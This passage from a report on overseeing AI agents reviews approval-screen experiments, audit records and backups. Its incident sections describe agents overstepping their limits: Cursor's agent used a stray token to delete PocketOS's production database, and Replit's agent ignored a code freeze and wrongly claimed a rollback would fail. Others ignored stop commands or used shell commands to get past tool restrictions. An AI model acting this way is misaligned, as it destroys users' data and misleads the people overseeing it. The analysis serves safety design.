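The difference is striking, but it doesn't show that the saved history was responsible, because one group had an AI assistant and the other wasn't allowed to use one. A third group with an ordinary coding assistant and no saved history would have separated the two effects. Even the better group found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

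One reason may be that reviewers had to decide what to look for, while the automated auditors received a list of claims and judged each one. A bank could combine the approaches by having software extract every claim from a churn report and check it against the history, then having a person review the disputed claims.

That person would still have work to do, because AI auditors raise false alarms. In one session, an audit agent objected to a supposed statistical error but withdrew the objection after a participant pointed to a figure. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a much larger audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined 659 papers in detail and reported 872 "major errors". An astrophysicist looked at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew and considered one of the disputed claims perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the errors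 were the AI's own and that experts ended up spending their time correcting it.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best recall by automated checkers on errors in policy research rose from about 30 to 99 percent in eighteen months. But a checker with high recall can still wrongly flag many sound claims, so a bank choosing one should also ask about its precision.

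### A clearer record can raise false confidence

People also need to read a record critically, which a better display doesn't guarantee. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The tasks were ones like comparing ticket prices, so the findings apply only loosely to data science.

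In the first study, participants used the standard log of the agent's steps. One participant asked for a pizza, and the log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Another task was to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find.

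The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reader could accept a flawed churn report for the same reason if it describes cleaning, testing and modelling in a sensible order but doesn't show a bad join.

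For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log. Icons showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and links led to the evidence. Each of the 12 new participants judged eight finished answers, four with the standard log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard log | New interface |
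|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent only because they stopped rejecting right answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted also rose, by 0.85 standard deviations. With the standard log, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this useful difference disappeared with the new interface.

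The study was small, and all the participants worked at a large technology company. The 95 percent interval for the rise in false confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, and the interval for the time saving includes zero. But the rise in false confidence is consistent with the findings on MUSE, which raised users' confidence without helping them solve more tasks than a simpler interface.

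The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. It would be safer to base each tick on an independent check of the data, as RADAR does, and to mark the item "unchecked" when no such check exists.

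### From keeping a record to checking it

A record helps only if an auditor can use it to find the evidence for a claim, as the coding agent's omitted warning showed. That evidence should come from events the software logged, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as it was about the pizza order.

An auditor also needs to see failed and abandoned attempts, such as the debugging steps that DatawiseAgent discards. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) lists selecting results after the fact among four faults found in two AI scientist systems. If the churn agent tries ten definitions of a lost customer and reports only the most dramatic result, the final script will look sound on its own.

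A well-organised record helps prevent errors only if someone checks it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which draws on interviews with seventeen software developers, describes oversight as mostly spot-checking and rules of thumb. Data teams may well do the same. An organisation can make checking more likely by naming a person to do it, giving them time to check before anyone acts on the conclusions, and occasionally planting an error to see whether they find it.

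Approvals need their own entries in the record. Suppose an analyst at the bank approves a new churn model and it starts sending offers to the wrong people. A line reading "approved" would be almost useless to an investigator. A useful entry contains at least the following:

| What to record | Example | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace model 3 with model 4 for all retail customers, with the full command and settings | Whether the software did what the person approved |
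| Data version | The customer table as saved on 1 December, with a code that changes if the data change | Whether the results can be reproduced |
| Evidence shown | The test results, warnings and code changes on the approver's screen | Whether the approver missed a warning or never saw it |
| Approver | A named analyst, and whether they approved this action or had set a standing permission | Who made the decision, or whether software made it |
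| Time | When the request appeared, when the analyst answered and when the action ran | Whether there was time to read it, and whether anything changed before it ran |

The evidence is probably the easiest of these to lose. The figures on a live dashboard change, so the system has to save a copy of what the approver saw rather than a link. The bank should keep these entries, protected from editing, for as long as the model's decisions might be challenged or the law requires.

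The software can also prevent harm by checking the data version and the times before it acts. If the customer table changes after the analyst approves the new model but before the bank starts using it, the software can hold the replacement and request the analyst's approval again.

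## Deleted databases and missing confirmations

A record of approvals is little use if the agent never asks for approval. Since 2025, several agents have deleted live data without asking. The best-documented cases involve coding agents and general assistants, but a churn agent with access to a bank's database could do the same.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it lost its live database to Cursor, a coding tool whose agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He gives this sequence:

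1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details didn't work.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
4. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program use an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions.
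5. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, without asking anyone to confirm.
6. The volume held the production database, the one customers relied on. Its backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

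Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within 10 minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

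Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and argued that written instructions to a model can't be the only safety layer. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old part of Railway's system that lacked the usual delay before deletion.

Railway accepts more of the responsibility in its longer account. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but this window didn't apply to deletions made through the API. Railway's off-site disaster backups survived, but the deletion made backups look unavailable on screen.

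This gap existed at least eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent, repeating the warning in the documentation.

Cursor and Anthropic appear to have said nothing publicly in the days that followed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company, and ABC News had asked both for comment.

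### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, which many headlines called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The conversation already included the deletion and a demand for an explanation, so an apology citing the broken rules was a likely reply, whatever had caused the deletion.

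The text also seems to misapply one of the rules. It quotes a ban on destructive Git commands, but the agent deleted the volume through a request to Railway, not a Git command. So the rule may not have covered the deletion, and a company that believed the confession might leave the rule unchanged.

An investigator should work from the logs. They can show which files the agent opened, where it found the token and what it sent to Railway. The investigator can also use them to check parts of the confession, such as the statement that the agent had not read Railway's documentation.

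### A code freeze, an inbox and a test copy

Replit's agent, which builds software from a user's descriptions, was involved in a similar incident in July 2025. The investor Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze by telling the agent in words to make no changes, but it deleted his production data anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

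If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. PocketOS nearly made the same mistake when its backups looked unavailable. A data team should practise restoring a table before it has to, and should ask the storage provider, not the agent, what is recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced new safeguards, including automatic separation of development and production databases. In its October 2025 release notes, Replit said that deleted databases would remain recoverable for seven days, at first only through the support team. This protects a customer whose agent deletes a whole database. If the agent only emptied the tables, the customer would lose the same data but would need a rollback to recover it.

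In another case, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adds that the agent did not stop when she told it to. Her confirmation requirement and her stop command were both just instructions to the model. Both kinds of control need enforcement from outside the model. For example, a button that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox could enforce a stop.

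Such incidents have continued with newer models. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the user had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, led from that copy to the real files.

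Cross also describes how William Baude, a law professor, lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November when he asked Claude to renumber some pages. He got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

### Which measure would have stopped each incident

The table below applies five possible safeguards to three of the incidents. The answers are inferences from the published accounts.

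| Measure | PocketOS | Replit | Inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced confirmation | Would have stopped it if the request showed that the volume held live data | Would probably have stopped it, because the user wanted no changes | Would have held the first deletion |
| Narrower credentials | Would have stopped it if the token could only change domains | Would have stopped it if the agent could only read production data during the freeze | Would have stopped it if the agent could sort mail but not delete it |
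| Separate environments | Would have stopped it only if the agent could not find a production token | Would have stopped it if the agent could reach only the development database | Practice on a test inbox would have spared the real one |
| Delayed deletion | Would have allowed 48 hours to undo it | Would have helped if the agent deleted the whole database | Would have helped if deleted messages went to a trash folder |
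| Independent backups | Would not have stopped it, but did restore the data | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss |

The confirmation would have to reach a person. Crane suggests making whoever requests a deletion type the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as a human. The agent's request already contained the volume's ID. He also suggests approval by text message or email, which would work better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

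The approval request also has to make clear what is at stake. A reader couldn't tell from the volume's ID, which began "3d2c42fb", whether it held test data or live reservations. Someone who knew only that the agent was working in staging might well have approved the deletion.

Even a confirmation built into the software can fail. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. When a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee called it a critical bug.

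Credentials limited in the right way would have avoided the need to decide what to show a person. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, although the token creation process didn't make this option obvious.

A token limited to one environment might not have protected PocketOS's database. Web domains usually belong to the live site, so a token for managing them would probably need access to production, where the database was. PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, one that could change domains but not delete storage. The equivalent for a churn agent is read-only access to the bank's data.

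Delayed deletion also works only if the delay is long enough for someone to notice that the data is missing. Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API so that an "overeager agent" couldn't destroy data with one request. But the PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. If a bank lost data at that time and its analysts returned on Monday morning, they would discover the loss after the window had closed. A 48-hour window is also too short for a table that the bank uses once a quarter, because its loss could go unnoticed for weeks.

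A delay can also look like a failure. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another forum thread, a Railway customer kept repeating a deletion because the deleted volumes were still listed and they thought it hadn't worked. An agent could make the same mistake and then try a more forceful method. Railway emails the customer a link to cancel the deletion, which gives a person a chance to notice an unwanted one.

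Railway's own built-in agent takes another approach. According to Abdelwahab, it prepares destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. The support forum offers conflicting evidence about how well this works:

- danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, believed the agent had erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed discarded changes, which had never taken effect.
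- johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, reported that the agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody has established whether the user approved the change or the review step failed.

### What 290 reports add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of problems with agents' access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 coding tools. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approvals.) Most of the reports came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws.

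The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290. They then reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

These figures can't give an incident rate because nobody knows how many sessions the users of these tools ran over those two years. Public reports are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, and they can't report damage they haven't noticed. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but that difference may reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain.

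The collection is much better for learning how things go wrong. A report can have several causes:

| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The agent took an action that didn't match what the user wanted | 130 |
| The agent did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| A technical safeguard failed or got in the way of legitimate work | 147 |
| Fixed access rules were too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
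| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| An approval prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |

The last two rows make up what Zhong and colleagues call user review, which contributed to 105 reports, six of them counted in both rows. In the 80 reports with automatic approval, the action could go ahead without a person looking at it. Some of the 105 may also describe weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. The total is therefore not a count of harmful actions that people reviewed and approved.

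The reports about uninformative prompts are more troubling for advocates of confirmations because the safeguard was enabled in these cases. In one, the prompt displayed only the first of several linked commands. In another, a user approved what looked like a routine setup script, and malicious code hidden in the script sent files to an attacker.

An approval can also cover far more than the user intended. One user clicked "allow always" during a software installation, and the agent deleted the documents, downloads and desktop files in their home folder. Genie Code's "Always allow" setting carries a similar risk for data teams.

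At least one report describes a confirmation that worked. A user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt stopped it. People have little reason to file a complaint when a confirmation works, so the collection almost certainly understates how often confirmations help.

Of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, 38 involved instructions that the agent ignored, 28 involved instructions that had dropped out of its context during a long session, and some involved both. Ying and colleagues tested the second kind of failure, which a better model alone can't prevent.

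Agents also got around software checks. In 77 reports, an agent bypassed a restriction on one of its built-in tools by running a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. One Cursor user lost more than 350 gigabytes despite having turned on protection against file deletion. A bank should test whether its own confirmations still appear when a script includes a deletion.

### Undoing an action or approving it

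Copies of the data, not confirmations, rescued PocketOS, Lemkin and Baude, which is a good reason to put recoverability first. A backup also works even if the software failed to recognise a dangerous command, the user approved it without reading it, or the user named the wrong table. It also lets people judge an action by its results, which are often easier to understand than the code.

Zhong and colleagues built a system around this idea called YoloFS, which sits between an agent and the computer's files:

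1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS stores any changes separately and leaves the real files alone.
2. The agent sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, it can return to an earlier state.
3. If the agent tries to open a protected file, such as one containing passwords, YoloFS holds the attempt and asks the user.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files. The agent can't make this decision.

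The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the real files were safe in all 11. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks but accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a script had copied a project's source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

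Those three would have depended on the user's final review, which the study didn't test because software simulated the user. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. It would be harder for both the agent and the user to notice one in a folder with thousands of data files.

On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS required an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the success rates were similar. Part of the reduction came from letting the agent work freely inside the project folder, which is reasonable when every change there can be undone.

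However, some actions can't be undone. Leaks of secrets such as passwords made up 17 percent of the incidents and attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection, and restoring a file doesn't remove a copy that someone else already has. Of all cases with a known outcome, 40 percent involved some permanent loss, although people who recover easily are probably less likely to post about it.

A simple formula helps to separate what each safeguard does:

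expected loss = p × (D + u × V)

Here *p* is the chance that a harmful action goes ahead, *D* is the harm from the disruption it causes, *u* is the chance that recovery fails, and *V* is the value of what would then be lost for good. Confirmations and narrower credentials reduce *p*, backups and delayed deletion reduce *u*, and practising recovery reduces *D*.

If the churn agent overwrites the customer table, good backups can bring *u* close to zero. But if it sends the table to an outside company, *u* is 1 regardless of backups, so the bank can only reduce *p*. *D* also matters. PocketOS recovered its data, but the rental companies had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

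Zhong and colleagues recommend making changes reversible where possible and controlling access when they can't be reversed. In the churn project, the agent could clean and overwrite its own copy of the customer table without asking. Sending offers to customers or sharing their records would need an enforced confirmation. The agent should have no permission to delete the raw data or its backups. A person would then have fewer requests to judge, and only ones that deserve attention.

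YoloFS would not have been enough at PocketOS, because it controls files on the user's computer and could not have undone a request to Railway. It might have stopped the agent from reading the token, but only if the file containing the token was outside the project folder or the user had protected it.

It could also use a lot of storage in data work, because opening a file to change it makes a full copy. Correcting one column in a 500-gigabyte file would need another 500 gigabytes. A data platform that keeps earlier versions of its tables would usually be a better choice.

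### The nearest cases in data science

None of the incidents above involved a dedicated data science agent. Zhong and colleagues searched for reports about coding tools, so data science could appear in their collection only when someone used a coding agent for it. A few people did:

- Claude Code deleted 11 hours of output from an image recognition model without permission and restarted the job while the user was asleep.
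- During a two-hour session, Claude Code overwrote a custom model file with the wrong data, despite written rules meant to protect it.
- Claude changed a script so that it automatically deleted 50 voice samples, destroying selections the user had made over seven sessions.

The image recognition output was probably replaceable, since the same model could process the same images again in another 11 hours. Losing the voice samples was worse because they reflected a person's judgement. A backup policy based only on file size or computing time would not account for this, and a bank could make the same mistake with a small table of customer complaints that its staff had labelled by hand.

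An enforced confirmation would have preserved the overnight job's output, because the request would have waited until someone could answer it in the morning. An output folder that the agent could add to but not delete from would also have protected the results, and the agent could have kept working.

Another report shows how a safeguard designed for ordinary programming can fail in data science. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. The sandbox blocked the graphics processor, which many machine learning jobs need, so users had to turn off all of its protections to train or run their models.

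## Experiments on what people approve

A confirmation prevents harm only if the person asked rejects harmful requests. If Railway had asked someone at PocketOS to confirm the deletion, that person would still have had to recognise it as a mistake. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people reject such requests. Both involved agents doing everyday office and personal tasks, so applying the results to data science agents is an inference.

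The main measure is the unsafe approval rate, which is how often people approve requests that break the user's limits. Researchers report it alongside the legitimate approval rate, the same rate for requests that respect those limits.

### Four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review requests from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each person used one of four approval screens. After two practice requests, they decided on 12 more, six of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

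Most of the unsafe requests looked harmless because the problem came from what the agent had done earlier and wasn't visible in the step awaiting approval.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
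| Exact arguments | The full details of the call, such as the file and the recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | Those details, the user's original limits and every earlier step in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | The same facts as the full log, plus one statement of what the action would lead to, with links to the evidence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

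With the conventional prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. There were 27 fewer unsafe approvals with the full log and 37 fewer with the summary, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent suggests that the log reduced unsafe approvals by between 10 and 35 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

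It is harder to tell which information helped, because the log screen added both the user's limits and the agent's history, and the two simpler screens showed neither. Someone who had set the limits an hour earlier might remember them, so the experiment may overstate how much the log would help that person. A colleague approving on someone else's behalf would be in much the same position as the volunteers.

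The better screens also had drawbacks. Participants' median decision time was twice as long with the summary as with the conventional prompt, and they rated their workload more than 50% higher. They also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

The extra refusals and reviewing time matter more when unsafe requests are rare. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is surely far more than a reviewer would see at work. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the experiment, switching from the conventional prompt to the summary would stop about three more harmful actions. It would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and, at the median times, almost five more hours of reviewing. The switch could be worthwhile when an agent is working on a bank's live customer table, but clearly not when it is working on scratch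 files.

### What the summary added

The summary and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them shows whether organising the evidence helps the reviewer. The raw gap was 8.3 percentage points in the summary's favour. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, task type, task length and the order of the requests, the gap was 7.9 points in the summary's favour. The 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points in the summary's favour to 3.8 points in the log's favour. The summary could therefore have prevented a large share of the unsafe approvals, made no difference or made things slightly worse.

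The interval is wide mainly because only 20 people used each screen. Each person made six decisions about unsafe requests, and those decisions are not fully independent, since a trusting person will tend to approve several. But even a calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval that includes zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size, a new study would need about 455 decisions about unsafe requests per screen, nearly four times the 120 in this study, and more still to allow for repeated decisions by the same person. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

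The evidence that the summary saved time is slightly stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

The summary did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases and that a small diagram of the chain might work better. The groups are very small, so this is only tentative evidence.

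People may also trust a summary that is wrong or incomplete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display of an agent's work raised people's confidence in wrong answers. In the approval experiment, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy somewhat better with the summary than with the log. But no one in that experiment saw a deliberately wrong summary, and the researchers call for a study that tests one. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary might well approve whatever it omits.

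### Blocking without a person

The software that writes these summaries can also block actions itself. It records every call the agent makes and tracks which files came from which data. Before a consequential action, it compares the likely effect with the user's limits and returns one of three results: allowed, violation, or not enough evidence.

Hossain and colleagues tested this separately, without human reviewers, using agents that ran on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each agent went through 120 runs designed to lead it into a forbidden action and 120 harmless ones. The software approved everything in one setting and blocked violations and cases with too little evidence in the other.

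| | Llama agent, no blocking | Llama agent, blocking | Qwen agent, no blocking | Qwen agent, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden action carried out | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

This is a large reduction for a small loss of useful work. But the comparison is with approving everything, and the test cases differed from those in the user study, so the result doesn't show that software beats a human reviewer. The 120 runs also came from only 24 task templates, each run five times.

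Blocking worked this well because the software had a complete record and limits it could check. When the researchers hid part of the record, the software detected only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Blocking every case with missing evidence then cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7 percent. Gaps like this would be common at a bank where analysts copy tables into their own notebooks, outside the system that keeps the record. Hossain and colleagues propose sending uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which seems a much better use of a reviewer's time than asking them about everything.

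### Rules written in advance

A user could also decide before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands.

Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The user had not ruled out these seven, so the results are not quite unsafe approval rates.

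Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- One group approved or refused every action.
- In the automated review group, a language model allowed actions that it judged to fit the task and sent the rest to the participant.
- The third group wrote rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

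| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

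Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined after the random assignment had ended, because Yan needed more participants for that group. This could have distorted the comparison, but the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, among only the participants Yan had assigned at random.

The 53.9 percent figure for automated review consists entirely of participants' own refusals, because the model could not block anything and sent all seven overreach actions to them, along with three necessary ones. The model usefully removed eight unnecessary prompts without letting any overreach action skip human review. But it made only one fixed decision about each of 18 actions, so the experiment can't provide an error rate for automated review.

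### How users approved the overreach themselves

The advance rules blocked so little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total, which ended as follows:

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
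|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Participants in the rules group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. If they had refused each kind of action as often as the people who reviewed every action individually, they would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach actions, slightly more than that group did. The rules group therefore blocked a smaller share because of how its participants responded to the prompts.

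Some of the difference could come from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about it later, so those prompts went to the more permissive participants. But this can't explain all of the difference, because even if every action settled by an "allow" or "never" rule counted as a refusal, people in the rules group would have approved 54 percent of the overreach, still well above 40 percent.

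One of the seven actions, calling the airport to confirm the flight, was also a doubtful case. Almost everyone in every group allowed it, and many users would welcome it. Without the airport call, the approval rates at the prompts were 32 percent for people who approved each action and 61 percent for people with rules, so the pattern does not depend on that action.

It is not known why writing rules was associated with more approvals, because the experiment compared three complete designs and can't isolate the cause. Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risk. People's earlier answers also predicted their approvals poorly. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" to a question about a similar action before the day began but then received a prompt because their rule was "ask". People approved the action in 24 of those cases.

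Every action involving private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have been an excellent rule for that category. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, although they couldn't have known which actions were coming. In other categories, "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. "Deleting something" covers both a duplicate itinerary and a permanent record, so neither "allow" nor "never" fits the whole category. A single rule for a bank's scratch tables and its customer records would have the same problem.

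Narrower rules might help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers permissions tied to particular files, folders and recipients. If the user lets the agent search one project folder, later searches there need no approval, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt. In a study, 16 participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permissions were limited in this way, and 15 preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts. The study mostly measured choices and preferences, so it is not clear that these users were safer.

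For the churn project, an analyst could let the agent drop any table without approval if the agent created it that day and nothing else has read it. If raw customer data were off limits, only the remaining tables would need a prompt, and the confirmation screen would have to show enough for the analyst to judge whether each one should be dropped.

### Dropping a "temporary" table

Suppose that while building the churn model in April, the agent saved customers' spending patterns in a table called tmp_spend_bands. Nobody moved the data somewhere permanent before the release, so the live model still reads that table every night. In December, an analyst asks the agent to free up storage by removing temporary tables, without touching anything the live model uses. The agent judges from the name that the table is temporary and asks to drop (delete) it.

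Here is how each of the four screens from the experiment might present that request:

| Screen | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | "Delete a temporary table?" |
| Exact arguments | The command to drop tmp_spend_bands, and the fact that it is in the production database |
| Full log | The command, the analyst's instruction and 40 dated entries. One from April records that the nightly scoring job began to read the table |
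| Summary of consequences | The instruction and the command, followed by: "The live churn model reads this table every night. Dropping it would remove two of the model's inputs." Links lead to the April entry and to last night's run |

The analyst would almost certainly approve the conventional prompt, because they asked for temporary tables to be deleted. If they saw the exact arguments, the word "production" might make them hesitate, but production databases contain plenty of tables that are safe to delete. They could find the answer in the log, but only by reading 40 entries and connecting one of them with the table's name. The summary states that connection.

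The mistake is realistic. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) told agents running on small models to remove everything an application did not use. Agents dropped a backup copy of the orders table because it was not on the list of tables in use.

Approving the drop might crash the scoring job that night, which someone will probably notice in the morning. Or the job might fill in missing values with zeros and produce normal-looking scores, in which case the bank may send offers to the wrong customers for weeks.

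The summary could still fail as it did in the experiment. Suppose a nightly job copies tmp_spend_bands into a second table, a saved query combines that table with account data, and the model reads the result. A summary that mentioned only the nightly copy would be true but nearly useless, because it would leave out the live model. The screen should show the whole chain, from the temporary table to the live model, even if that takes four lines instead of one.

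It should also show the limits of the evidence. If the bank's records cover only the last 30 days, they may not include a report that reads the table once a quarter. "No other readers found in the last 30 days" is much safer than "No other readers".

### Designing the confirmation screen

Hossain and colleagues designed the summary screen around four principles, all of which suit this case. It quotes the user's limits word for word, shows the exact action, states the combined consequence, and links each claim to evidence the reviewer can open. If the command changes after the review, the software checks it again.

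Information about the consequence should come from the database's records rather than from the agent, because an agent that understood what the table was for would probably not have proposed dropping it. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68 percent of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as though nothing had gone wrong.

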